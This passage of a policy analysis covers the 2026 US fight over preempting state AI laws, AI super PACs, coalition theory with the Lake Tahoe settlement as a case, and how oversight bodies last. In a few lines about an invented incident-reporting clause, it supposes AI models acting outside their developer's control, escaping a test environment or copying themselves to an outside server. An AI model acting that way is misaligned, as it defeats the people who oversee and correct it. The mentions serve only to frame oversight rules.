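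On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals asked the Senate's leaders for three things as a minimum, in a letter published by ARI (2026). They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and independent auditors to examine models whether or not the developers agree. They also wanted federal law to set a floor that states can build on, arguing that Congress should not give up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

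This counts against Leicht's view that the alliance could never unite behind narrow safety measures. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, signed a letter that was almost entirely about catastrophic risk and mentioned protections for children who use chatbots only as something else that deserved attention. Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. But the letter did not test the harder part of his argument. It asked for safety standards and state powers together, so no signatory had to give anything up.

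The list of signatories was also shorter and less varied than the opposition of 2025. Seven of the 20 organisations are clearly safety groups, including ARI, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. Most of the rest campaign on consumer rights, child safety, digital rights or clean government. No union signed, although unions had been prominent in 2025. Nor did any creators' organisation or any of the open-source camp's leading bodies. Public Knowledge and Demand Progress Action are sympathetic to open technology, but neither represents people who publish models. The Institute for Family Studies was the only obviously conservative signatory, a year after governors, senators and Bannon had joined the opposition.

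Some of this comes from comparing different things. The opposition of 2025 included everyone who spoke against a measure, while a letter includes only those whom the organisers asked and who replied in time. A better comparison is with the letter ARI had also organised a week earlier, which asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. Voice actors and two free-market groups signed that letter but not the one asking for binding standards. Free-market groups could hardly have signed the later letter, but nothing in it conflicts with what voice actors want. It was probably too far from their main concern.

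### The super PACs

A super PAC is a campaign fund that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First launched some months later to support stronger safeguards, with significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a linked non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

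Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for large developers. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, and Sledge's analysis of federal records attributes $21.3 million of that, about 42 per cent, to Bores's race. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives slightly higher figures, with more than $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him. Although the safety camp outspent the accelerationists by nearly two to one, Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the accelerationists did not get a friendlier congressman.

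Leicht thought this made the camps less willing to compromise. The choice of a moderate like Bores as a target persuaded the safety camp that accelerationists would not bargain in good faith. Each network then had a reason to oppose whomever the other supported, and congressional leaders began advising members to take no position on AI at all. That advice may be the most damaging effect, because a compromise needs politicians who have a position and can move from it. But money can't be the only cause of the division. The two camps had disagreed about binding rules since at least 2023, and ARI's commitments to its allies were reason enough for it to reject the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

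Both networks became more cautious as voters turned against data centres and worried about their jobs. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most expensive exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two funds linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left.

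The cryptocurrency fund that Leading the Future had copied also did badly. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the fund won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A fund can advertise a high success rate by mostly backing favourites, but politicians who know this have less reason to fear the fund.

Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress (Chow, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), so it's hard to separate voters' views on AI rules from their views of the Republican Party. Voters were clearer about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. None of the four camps was founded to oppose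 data centres, and politicians can benefit from that anger without any camp's help.

### After the midterms

The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats had been preparing their own bills in case they won, including one from Mark Warner of Virginia that would require tests of frontier models before release (IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The alliance can probably block a bill that preempts state laws and offers nothing in return, and Trump can probably block a strict federal law that leaves state laws in place.

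The fight over the December 2025 order has also continued outside Congress. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal move towards preemption since that order. One organisation with lawyers can keep up this kind of opposition for years without an alliance. The White House also turned to the largest companies for voluntary commitments, which did not need congressional approval.

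The signs of a break-up drawn from older disputes can now be checked against this one.

| Sign | In the preemption fight |
|---|---|
| The common opponent loses or gives up | Partly. Sponsors stopped proposing a ban with nothing in return, but still want preemption |
| Members blame different causes | Yes. Every concession the sponsors offered went to one part of the alliance and did little for the rest |
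| Some members pay and others benefit | Possibly. Safety donors paid for advertising that was mostly about children and civil rights |
| The issue is a sideline for an important member | Yes. Creators care more about replicas and copyright than about state safety laws |
| A member's income is at risk | No. Safety groups expect more money when employees of AI companies sell their shares |
| A postponed question is coming up | Yes. Members have not agreed what, if anything, would justify preemption |
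| An election is close | Not immediately, but the 2028 presidential primaries are already affecting plans |
| The technology has changed the question | Partly. The September letter began with that summer's incidents involving AI agents |
| A detail has become a matter of principle | Yes. Safety groups rejected even a narrow, three-year freeze |
| A friendly authority changes position | Yes. Blackburn went from blocking preemption to negotiating it |

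Five of the ten signs are clearly present, and three more are partly or possibly present. The Danish pharmacy study suggests that members with the least at stake leave first. In this alliance, those would probably be the performers in the creator-rights camp. SAG-AFTRA had already backed a national framework by the spring of 2026. Novelists and illustrators have less reason to leave.

Child-safety groups are harder to predict. They hesitated over their best offer in four years, but the House was narrowing it while they considered it. A firm offer of the Kids Online Safety Act, with the duty to protect children intact and their own state laws exempt from preemption, would test the alliance much more than anything Congress has yet offered them.

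## Whether the conditions for a negotiated settlement exist

Blocking preemption has not led the four camps to agree on any national rules. ACF researchers have studied how long-standing opponents sometimes stop fighting and write rules together. Opponents can do this without sharing a policy core, but they have to be at a stalemate and meet under conditions that American politics rarely provides.

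### How opponents come to terms

In the ACF's early versions, major change needed a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government, because people inside it hardly ever gave up their policy core beliefs, though learning could change the details. In 2007 Sabatier and Weible added two more paths to major change. One is a shock from inside the subsystem, such as an oil spill, that makes the dominant coalition doubt its own policies. The other is a negotiated agreement, which they needed to explain places like Lake Tahoe, where coalitions that had fought for decades agreed on a large change in policy. They set out nine conditions for such agreements, based on the ACF's ideas about how rival experts learn from each other and the advice of professional mediators.

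The basic condition for a settlement is a hurting stalemate, because people who can live with the present situation have little reason to give anything up. Negotiating with them is probably a waste of time. The parties should also have few attractive alternatives to a deal, since a group that expects to win in court will wait for the ruling.

The talks should include every group with a significant stake, even the difficult ones, and should decide by consensus, so that each group has a veto. In the United States, a group that is left out or outvoted can usually sue or lobby somewhere else, and Sabatier and Weible thought it quicker to satisfy such groups at the start than to let them undermine the agreement later.

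A neutral person should lead the meetings, and members of different coalitions should pay for them. A government agency usually can't be the only funder, because the ACF treats most agencies as members of a coalition. Sabatier and Weible suggest at least half a dozen meetings over a year or so, with the same people attending, because trust grows between individuals and a newcomer has to build it from scratch. Participants should report back to their organisations regularly, so that they don't agree to something those organisations would reject.

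The dispute has to be partly about facts, such as how serious a problem is and what causes it. Sabatier and Weible give abortion as an example of a conflict too purely moral to negotiate. Opponents also have to come to trust each other to listen, look for compromises and keep promises. They nearly always begin without that trust, so they need somewhere to build it.

Sabatier and Weible offered the list of nine conditions as advice on how to set up talks, and didn't say how many are enough.

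### Lake Tahoe

In the early 1960s, people agreed in general terms that Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, needed planning, but they disagreed once they saw specific plans. By 1964, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Development sparks call for Tahoe protection*, a regional commission had drafted a plan with a four-lane highway around the lake and a bridge across Emerald Bay. The group that later became the League to Save Lake Tahoe fought such proposals, and neither the highway nor the bridge was built. But 61 agencies had some authority over building, and hotels and houses kept going up.

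In 1969 the two states, with the approval of Congress, created the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency. It did little to slow development at first. According to Moonshine Ink's opinion piece *The Rise and Reinvention of the TRPA*, Harrah's put up an 18-storey casino tower on the south shore. The states strengthened the agency in 1980, and in 1982 it adopted environmental targets for the basin. By the mid-1980s, people had formed the distinct coalitions that Sabatier and Brasher described, one for development and one for preservation.

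In 1984 the agency adopted a regional plan. California's attorney general and the league sued, arguing that the plan did too little to protect the environment, and a federal judge stopped all new building while the case went on. The ban covered about 17,000 residential lots. Attempts to settle out of court failed. In July 1985 an appeals court extended the ban indefinitely, and the agency's board agreed to try workshops in place of lawsuits for three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). The agency's new director, William Morgan, who had worked at the lake for the Forest Service, proposed the workshops.

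Both sides of the Tahoe dispute had something to lose by waiting. Builders needed a deal. A representative of the north shore's chamber of commerce complained that the area had lost three banks and that business at some shopping centres had fallen by as much as 68 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preliminary Tahoe Accord Could See End to Long Battle*. The preservation side had won in court, but that year the Nevada legislature had come within one vote of leaving its agreement with California. California's lead lawyer believed that a withdrawal would make his lawsuit moot and end the building ban.

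Geoffry Ball, a trained facilitator, led scores of sessions with two dozen participants, including the league, the attorney general's office, property owners, casinos and local governments. He wrote every argument on butcher paper and put a star next to each concession. The parties agreed that nothing would be binding unless everyone accepted the whole package and an economic study found that the limits were not too harsh.

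After seven months they had an outline. In the next ten years, developers could add no more than 400,000 square feet of commercial floor space, about 6 per cent of what already existed. No new development could cover more than half of its site. Planners would assess how sensitive each of the 17,000 lots was, and owners of the most fragile ones could sell them to the government. No more than 1,700 homes could go up in five years. Owners who bought and preserved land elsewhere could build more on their own land.

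The purchases mattered because some owners would never be allowed to build the retirement homes they had planned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Peace for Tahoe*, Nevada's voters approved a $31 million bond issue for the purchases in 1986, and California had its own programme. The agency adopted the full plan in 1987. It generally allowed 300 new houses a year, and after an early period of tight limits the agency could issue permits faster if air and water quality improved. This was a clever way to handle a factual dispute, because people who thought careful building did the lake no harm could expect to build more later, while those who disagreed could expect the limits to stay.

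The Tahoe case doesn't fit the theory perfectly. The agency that hired the facilitator was also the defendant in the lawsuit. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial "Sunshine at Lake Tahoe" doubted that the parties would have settled without the suit and the building ban. A court order that stops all construction looks much like an outside shock, so Tahoe is poor evidence that talks alone can produce major change.

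The settlement has lasted, although the arguments have continued. By 1997 casino and ski resort operators were backing limits on growth because the scenery was their main advantage over other resorts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tahoe Summit Backs Efforts to Clear the Air*. *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change* (Weible and Sabatier, 2009) compared surveys from 1984 and 2001 of people involved in the lake's water quality policy. Some of the rival coalitions' beliefs had moved closer together, mainly because one coalition had changed its views more than the other. Participants had learned to work together, but they were no more likely than before to base their proposals on scientific evidence.

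The Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, which represented property owners and took part in the negotiations, also kept suing for compensation for earlier building bans until it lost in the Supreme Court in 2002. That year the league still described the agency as "essentially very pro-development", and environmentalists wanted the annual limit cut from 300 homes to as few as 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lake Stays Blue but Critics of Panel See Red*.

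In 2011 Nevada again threatened to leave the agreement, passing a law to withdraw unless the rules changed. A revised plan in 2012 kept many of the 1987 policies but gave local governments more control, and Earthjustice's *Lake Tahoe Protections Abandoned by Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* called it greatly weakened. The agency had rewritten its draft to meet objections from California's attorney general and the league. Other environmentalists sued and lost on appeal in 2016 (Legal Planet, *Tahoe Regional Planning Agency Wins Big in Ninth Circuit*, 2016). Twenty-five years after the settlement, the preservation side no longer agreed on whether to defend the plan or fight it.

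### Evidence from rivers

More general evidence comes from watershed partnerships, in which landowners, officials and environmentalists plan together for a river basin. Leach and Sabatier studied why people in these partnerships come to trust their adversaries. According to Koebele's (2016) summary of their work and later research, people are more likely to trust opponents if they think the process is fair, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and have few other places to get what they want. Beliefs still matter. Sabatier and his colleagues concluded that the greater the conflict between coalitions, the less likely a partnership was to agree on any plan or restore a river.

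Koebele's own case was Colorado, where a 2005 law set up nine roundtables, one for each of the state's eight main river basins and one for the Denver area, and required a range of interests to take part. In 2013 the governor ordered the first statewide water plan, and the roundtables had to contribute to it. Koebele interviewed 28 participants. People from environmental and recreation groups formed a coalition that wanted to keep more water in the rivers. On some roundtables they gained the cooperation of farmers and city water suppliers by pointing out that healthy rivers brought money into the area, an argument that didn't depend on the farmers caring about fish.

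Koebele interviewed them before the roundtables had finished their plans, so her evidence covers the talks but not whether the cooperation survived the spending decisions. Her later study, *Cross‐Coalition Coordination in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes* (2020), compared three collaborative processes in the Colorado River basin. It linked the rules of each process to people's reasons for working with opponents and to the resulting policies.

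She has also described a weaker form of cooperation, which she calls averting a common enemy. In the Sierra Institute interview *The Way of the Future* (2019), she imagines two coalitions that disagree over whether to build reservoirs or pay people to use less water. A drought gets so bad that some users are cut off, and both coalitions accept a change in how the existing reservoirs operate. The change may last only until the rain comes, though the coalitions may also discover goals they didn't know they shared. The AI camps' common enemies so far have been bills. A bill can die in a day, which would give the camps less time to get to know each other than a drought that lasts months or years.

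Koebele warns that collaboration can stall, produce poor solutions, leave out important people and entrench conflict. California's CALFED programme shows how it can fail after a good start when the parties put off the hardest question and can still go to court. In 1994 state and federal agencies, cities, farmers and environmental groups signed an accord on the delta that supplies much of the state's water, but they left open who would pay in the long run. In 2000 the agencies adopted a 30-year plan, but the federal money came slowly and the water users never agreed on their share. When fish numbers collapsed, environmental groups went back to court and won limits on pumping. The legislature replaced the programme in 2009.

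### AI policy in late 2026

Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, distinguishes collaborative subsystems, where rival coalitions disagree but cooperate, from adversarial ones, where they compete and there is high conflict. AI policy is clearly adversarial. The table scores AI policy against the nine conditions as of early December 2026. The scores are judgements, and someone else might score one or two conditions differently.

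| Condition | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hurting stalemate | Partly met | Five preemption attempts failed, but the groups behind ARI's September letter preferred strong state laws to a weak federal one |
| All main parties included | Unmet | Gold reported that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source companies when it shared its review framework |
| Neutral leader | Unmet | Axios reported that Senator Blackburn, the creators' main ally in the Senate, led the June talks |
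| Decision by consensus | Partly met | Londono noted that a bill has to survive a presidential veto, but none of the camps has a veto |
| Funding from several sides | Unmet | Sledge found that the two rival campaign networks spent $50.7 million on primaries |
| Time and steady membership | Unmet | Newsquawk named Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar as the negotiators in July, a month after Blackburn's talks |
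| Disputes partly about facts | Partly met | The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would affect their views |
| Trust | Unmet | Leicht thought the campaign against Bores had convinced the safety camp that accelerationists would not bargain in good faith |
| Few attractive alternatives | Unmet | Broadband Breakfast reported that one privacy group had contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 |

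The stalemate is the most debatable condition. Accelerationists and the safety camp are both frustrated, but frustration isn't enough, and nobody in AI policy is in the position of a Tahoe builder who has a lot and a loan but no right to build. The safety camp can live with California's law for another year, especially if it expects better terms later. Most of the open-source camp is reasonably content because people can still publish model weights without a licence.

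The closest thing to Tahoe's building ban was the export control order of June 2026, but it applied only to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department soon lifted it. A ban on releasing any powerful model would hurt accelerationists, open-source developers and the large labs, but much of the safety camp would welcome it. To get that camp to negotiate, somebody would also have to threaten the state laws it relies on, as Nevada threatened California's lawsuit.

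The score for facts would be higher without the creator-rights camp. Evidence could narrow the arguments over how dangerous open weights are, or how much a reporting duty costs a start-up, but it couldn't settle whether a novelist has the right to refuse to let AI companies train on their work.

### Too many other routes

According to Sabatier and Weible, a coalition's behavior depends partly on how much agreement a major change needs and how many places people can take their case. In Switzerland or the Netherlands, strong habits of consensus push coalitions towards compromise. In the United States, a federal law needs broad support, which gives coalitions a reason to bargain, but a group that dislikes the bargain can go to a state legislature, a court, a federal agency or the White House.

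Each AI policy camp has its own way to pursue its goals outside a negotiated settlement. The safety camp has won laws in California and New York. Creators can sue, and the writers who settled with Anthropic conceded nothing about future training. Accelerationists have had the president's support, including his December 2025 order against state AI laws. Open-source developers can publish their models, and no later agreement will undo a release.

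These routes are uncertain, and none will give a camp everything it wants, but a camp may still prefer them to a year of negotiating with its opponents. Optimism makes negotiation less attractive, because two camps can each expect to win the same court case. Litigation helped negotiation at Tahoe because it blocked building for everyone. AI cases are piecemeal, so a ruling for authors against one developer leaves the other camps free to carry on as before.

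No forum has included all four camps, but one series came close. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild of America West attended the first, and Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the second. But most people came once, spoke to senators more than to each other, and didn't have to agree on anything. In their May 2024 roadmap, the four senators called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most of the disputed questions to Senate committees.

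None of the 2026 negotiations over preemption was even that broad. The Georgetown workshop of July 2025 had a better format, but its host was a research centre that began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, so accelerationists would have reason to call it one side's forum.

A general settlement on the Tahoe model is therefore unlikely for now. But the camps could agree on a single rule with little trust between them and without resolving their differences, as long as each has its own reason to want the rule and the drafters word it carefully.

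### Agreeing on a rule without the reasons

In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people accept a rule or a result without agreeing on the theory behind it, as judges and legislators routinely do. One person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems are fragile, and a third because a rare plant might contain a medicine. All three can vote for the same law. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with deep differences live under common rules and show one another respect.

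He also described the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. The agreement that nobody should capture the regulator is an example, and it is easy to reach but settles very little.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed applying Sunstein's idea to AI policy because they worried about a split between researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. They suggested that the two groups could set their differences aside when the underlying question looks impossible to settle soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their model was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters came from very different philosophies and religions.

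Stix and Maas used three episodes to argue that scientists have more influence when they cooperate. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public quarrel in 2003 and, Stix and Maas think, lost a chance to shape policy as a result. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set common safety standards. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The cases are hand-picked, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it.

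They then suggested four areas where the two groups might want the same AI policy: publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and limiting technology that lets authorities or companies steer what people see and believe. On the first, people worried about fraud and people worried about future superhuman systems could both ask researchers to think before releasing their work.

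Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can be brittle. People who never discussed their reasons don't know where they will disagree, and a change in the technology may suddenly expose their differences. The agreement is also a stopgap, and signing it too early may cut off a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. If badly worded, it may rest on a vague principle, such as a call for responsible development. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, since the parties stop debating their differences without getting a working policy.

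Their proposal also assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper disputes won't be settled soon, and they acknowledge that others may disagree. Such disagreement is a bigger problem for the four camps than for the researchers the proposal was meant for, who all wanted governments to act. Many accelerationists deny that there is anything urgent to regulate, so they need a reason other than urgency to accept a rule.

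### One clause, four reasons

Suppose Congress is considering this invented clause on incident reporting:

A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develops a general-purpose AI model must report a serious incident to a federal office within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is serious if the model contributed to a death, caused more than $10 million in damage, acted outside its developer's control, or helped someone commit fraud by imitating a real person. The office must publish a summary within 90 days. States must accept the federal report as meeting their own reporting rules for the same incident, but may ask for further information.

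The safety camp would get early warnings, because a model that escapes from a test environment and harms nobody would still count. Safety advocates regard such cases as the most informative. The published summaries would also help them argue for stronger laws. Safety advocates could accept the treatment of the states, because the federal report would set a minimum that states could exceed.

The open-source camp would accept the clause mainly because it exempts volunteers and small companies and doesn't require large companies that publish weights to monitor everyone who downloads them. Those large companies do have to report what they learn about. Outside researchers would also see information that closed labs now keep private.

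Accelerationists have a weaker reason to agree, since they would prefer no reporting duty at all. But companies that face several state reporting rules would save work by writing one main report, and the federal office would have no power to delay a release. Those who believe that safety advocates exaggerate the danger should also expect a short list of incidents, which would support their view.

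The creator-rights camp gets the part about imitation. If criminals used a cloned voice to sell fake tickets to a singer's fans, the singer would have an official record of the fraud. This would help performers somewhat but do almost nothing for novelists, so the camp's support would probably be mild.

The clause would not need much rewriting to lose any one of them.

| Camp | Reason to accept | Amendment that would lose it |
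|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Early warnings and a public record | Keep all reports secret, or count only incidents that hurt someone |
| Open-source | No duty on small developers, and no duty to monitor downloads | Make whoever publishes a model report incidents involving every modified copy |
| Accelerationist | One main report, with no power to stop a release | Let the office suspend a model while it investigates |
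| Creator-rights | Official records of voice and likeness fraud | Bar the use of reports in any lawsuit |

The last amendment is the most likely to appear, since companies would say they can't be candid if every report becomes evidence against them. This is a serious argument, and American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. But a report on a cloned voice might reveal which recordings the model was trained on, and writers have already used Meta's own description of its training data against it in court. Congress could bar the reports as evidence in accident cases but still allow them in copyright cases. That version would give accelerationists less, but probably enough for them to accept it.

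Someone could also try to win over the safety camp by amending the clause to let the office suspend a dangerous model. Many in that camp would like the clause better, but the accelerationists would leave, and so would open-source developers who saw the start of a licensing system. Anyone proposing an amendment to please one camp has to check it against the other three camps' reasons. That requires knowing those reasons, which is a good argument for having the camps state them openly, even if they never debate them.

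Before anybody signs, the drafters should also test the wording by asking all four camps which specific cases a company would have to report. If a model copies itself to an outside server during a test and the staff delete the copy, the case is clearly covered. If a stranger modifies a published model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the answer depends on whether the modified copy still counts as the company's model, and the open-source and safety camps would probably disagree. A chatbot reproducing most of a novel isn't covered, which some authors may not have noticed. Lake's finding about the EU's consultation also suggests that specific wording matters, since demands framed as workable duties reached the final law more visibly than broad appeals did.

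The clause resembles the Tahoe rule that let building speed up if the lake improved. The camps can accept the same measurement because they expect different results from it, but that also makes the clause fragile. If companies report forty serious incidents in the first year, accelerationists will want to narrow the definition of a serious incident. If they report two, the safety camp will suspect that companies are hiding others.

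## How to build oversight that outlasts the alliance

If Congress passed the incident-reporting clause and the camps fell out a year later over how many incidents companies had reported, the clause would still be law. To end the oversight, someone would have to repeal the clause, defund the office or stop enforcement, and others could resist. Oversight can outlast the alliance that won it if it is hard to end and if someone besides the original allies has a reason to defend it.

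### When a programme is safe

One ACF hypothesis, in Weible and Nohrstedt's wording, is that the policy core of a government programme will not change significantly while the coalition that set it up stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a "hierarchically superior jurisdiction" imposes the change. If people who put living rivers first took over the state government in the dam dispute, the hypothesis predicts that the state would keep protecting rivers for as long as they governed, even if they rewrote the rules on fish ladders every year, though Congress could still order the dam built.

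The hypothesis doesn't imply that a programme ends when its founders lose power. Shocks, learning and negotiated agreements make major change possible but don't guarantee it, so a programme may last for years because nobody has managed to replace it. Being in power mostly means having members in positions of legal authority, such as legislators, agency officials and some judges. Sabatier and Weible describe a dominant coalition as one that has more such members than its rivals.

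Democrats supplied most of the votes for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and they control both legislatures. The danger to these state AI laws therefore comes from Congress and the federal courts, which can override them however popular they are at home. California has already faced this with cars. The successor to its 1990 electric car mandate would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The coalition behind that rule still ran the state in June 2025, when Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission the rule needed.

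The alliance that has blocked preemption protects these laws for now, but it is not the kind of coalition the hypothesis describes, because its members share few policy core beliefs and have never governed together. Better evidence comes from programmes that had to survive after their founders moved on.

### Reforms that lasted and reforms that unravelled

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. These included the overhaul of government purchasing in the 1990s. Steve Kelman, who led that overhaul, wrote in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that Patashnik had chosen reforms meant to benefit the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them. Most AI safety rules fit that description.

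Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the old policy subsystem and change who has a stake in the policy. Airline deregulation did both. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the start of 1985, so airlines that wanted the old rules back had no agency left to lobby. By then the established carriers had reorganised their routes around large hubs, and new low-fare airlines had entered the market. These companies wanted different things from government and never united behind a plan to restore the controls.

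The acid rain programme of 1990 is a closer match for AI, because it added a rule instead of removing one. Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and gave their owners permits that they could trade. A company that had cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits, so it would have lost money if Congress had dropped the cap. Emissions fell as planned. After 2005, regulators tried to tighten the limits, a court rejected their first attempt, and later rules restricted trading between states. By 2012 the original permits were almost worthless. The limits on pollution outlasted the trading system that had made them popular with business.

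The farm reform of 1996 shows how a reform can unravel when the old subsystem stays in place. Congress passed it while crop prices were high, replacing subsidies that rose when prices fell with payments that were set in advance and would shrink over seven years. The agriculture committees, the farm lobbies and the Department of Agriculture carried on as before. When prices dropped in 1998, Congress sent emergency aid, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support. In *Creating Competitive Markets*, Landy and Levin list the reform among those with poor or mixed results, along with Britain's privatised pension funds.

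Bad timing can end a reform even sooner. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, charged them higher premiums immediately for benefits that would come later. They protested, and Congress repealed the expansion the following year.

Patashnik already knew how each story ended when he looked for the causes, so his explanation needs support from larger samples. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he cited a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. It found that a federal programme in its first ten years had a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of dying or changing form, and about a 1 per cent chance of ending outright. Over the decade, the chance of dying or changing form is 34 to 40 per cent, and the chance of ending outright is about 10 per cent. A safety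 office that opened in 2027 would face three presidential elections in its first ten years, in 2028, 2032 and 2036.

He also cited Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress was less likely to repeal a law if it had drawn votes from both parties, regardless of the total number of votes. A mixed alliance therefore has some lasting value even if its members stop speaking to each other, because a law that both Republicans and Democrats voted for is harder for either party to attack as the other's project.

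A law can also survive only in part. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 got through ten years of Republican attacks, but Congress repealed its tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to restrain Medicare costs. Economists who helped design the law had considered such measures the most important for controlling spending. An AI law could similarly keep its reporting forms but lose its audits.

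### How agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) studied 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997, although people often say that government agencies live forever. The paper gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Politics was a major cause of agencies ending. An agency's risk of ending was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk was roughly twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House as when the parties shared power. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those that presidents or departments set up.

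The count overstates how much government work disappears. Lewis treats an agency as terminated if it loses its name, its location and part of its function, even if some staff carry on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the transport department.

An agency that goes unchallenged in its first years may still not be safe. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it, and they found that the risk of closure does not simply decline with age. They also found politicians less likely to close agencies when money was short, because closing one has its own costs.

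The Office of Technology Assessment is the closest precedent for an AI oversight body. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to advise congressional committees on science and technology. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and it published about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut government, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, was an easy early cut. They gave it only enough money to shut down, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the statute, but the office can't operate without funding.

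*Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares the technology office with the aviation board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the National Endowment for the Arts. Only the arts endowment survived, and Shockley credits the network of organisations around it. Arts groups across the country received its grants and fought for it, although Congress still cut its budget by almost 40 per cent. The technology office mainly served committee leaders, so once those leaders changed, few people outside Congress lost anything they would notice.

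Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and deregulation had already taken away most of the aviation board's work. Still, the comparison suggests a risk for AI testing centres that send confidential results to a few officials. A centre's work may be excellent, but if it closed, almost nobody would know what had been lost. Congress eventually wanted the advice again. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019, 24 years after the original office closed.

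### Laws that create their own defenders

A law can change later politics by giving people money, organisations or expectations that they then want to protect. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, urge analysts to ask whether a proposal would produce self-reinforcing feedback, which builds support, or self-undermining feedback, which reduces it. They think analysts usually consider only whether a proposal can pass.

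Policy feedback can also rearrange advocacy coalitions. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019), in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, traced Germany's energy debate from 1983 to 2013, while government support helped wind and solar power spread. The coalition for renewable energy became larger and more varied, and those for fossil fuels and nuclear power weakened. Some organisations entered the debate, some dropped out, and others joined or left a coalition. The researchers attribute these moves partly to policy making some industries richer and others poorer, and partly to people changing their minds as they saw how the technologies turned out. They chose Germany because the change there was extreme, so a law that mostly requires paperwork should have much smaller effects.

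AI safety rules start at a political disadvantage because companies notice the cost immediately, while the main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Similarly, Patashnik says that public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of a disease do a lot of good but win few devoted supporters. The drafters of an AI law can partly make up for this by including something people would miss if the law were repealed. Insurers could use published incident reports to set prices, and hospitals could check the reports before buying an AI system. SB 53 also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that would give researchers and start-ups access to expensive hardware, though the legislature has to fund it separately. A working cluster would give some of the open-source camp a reason to defend the law.

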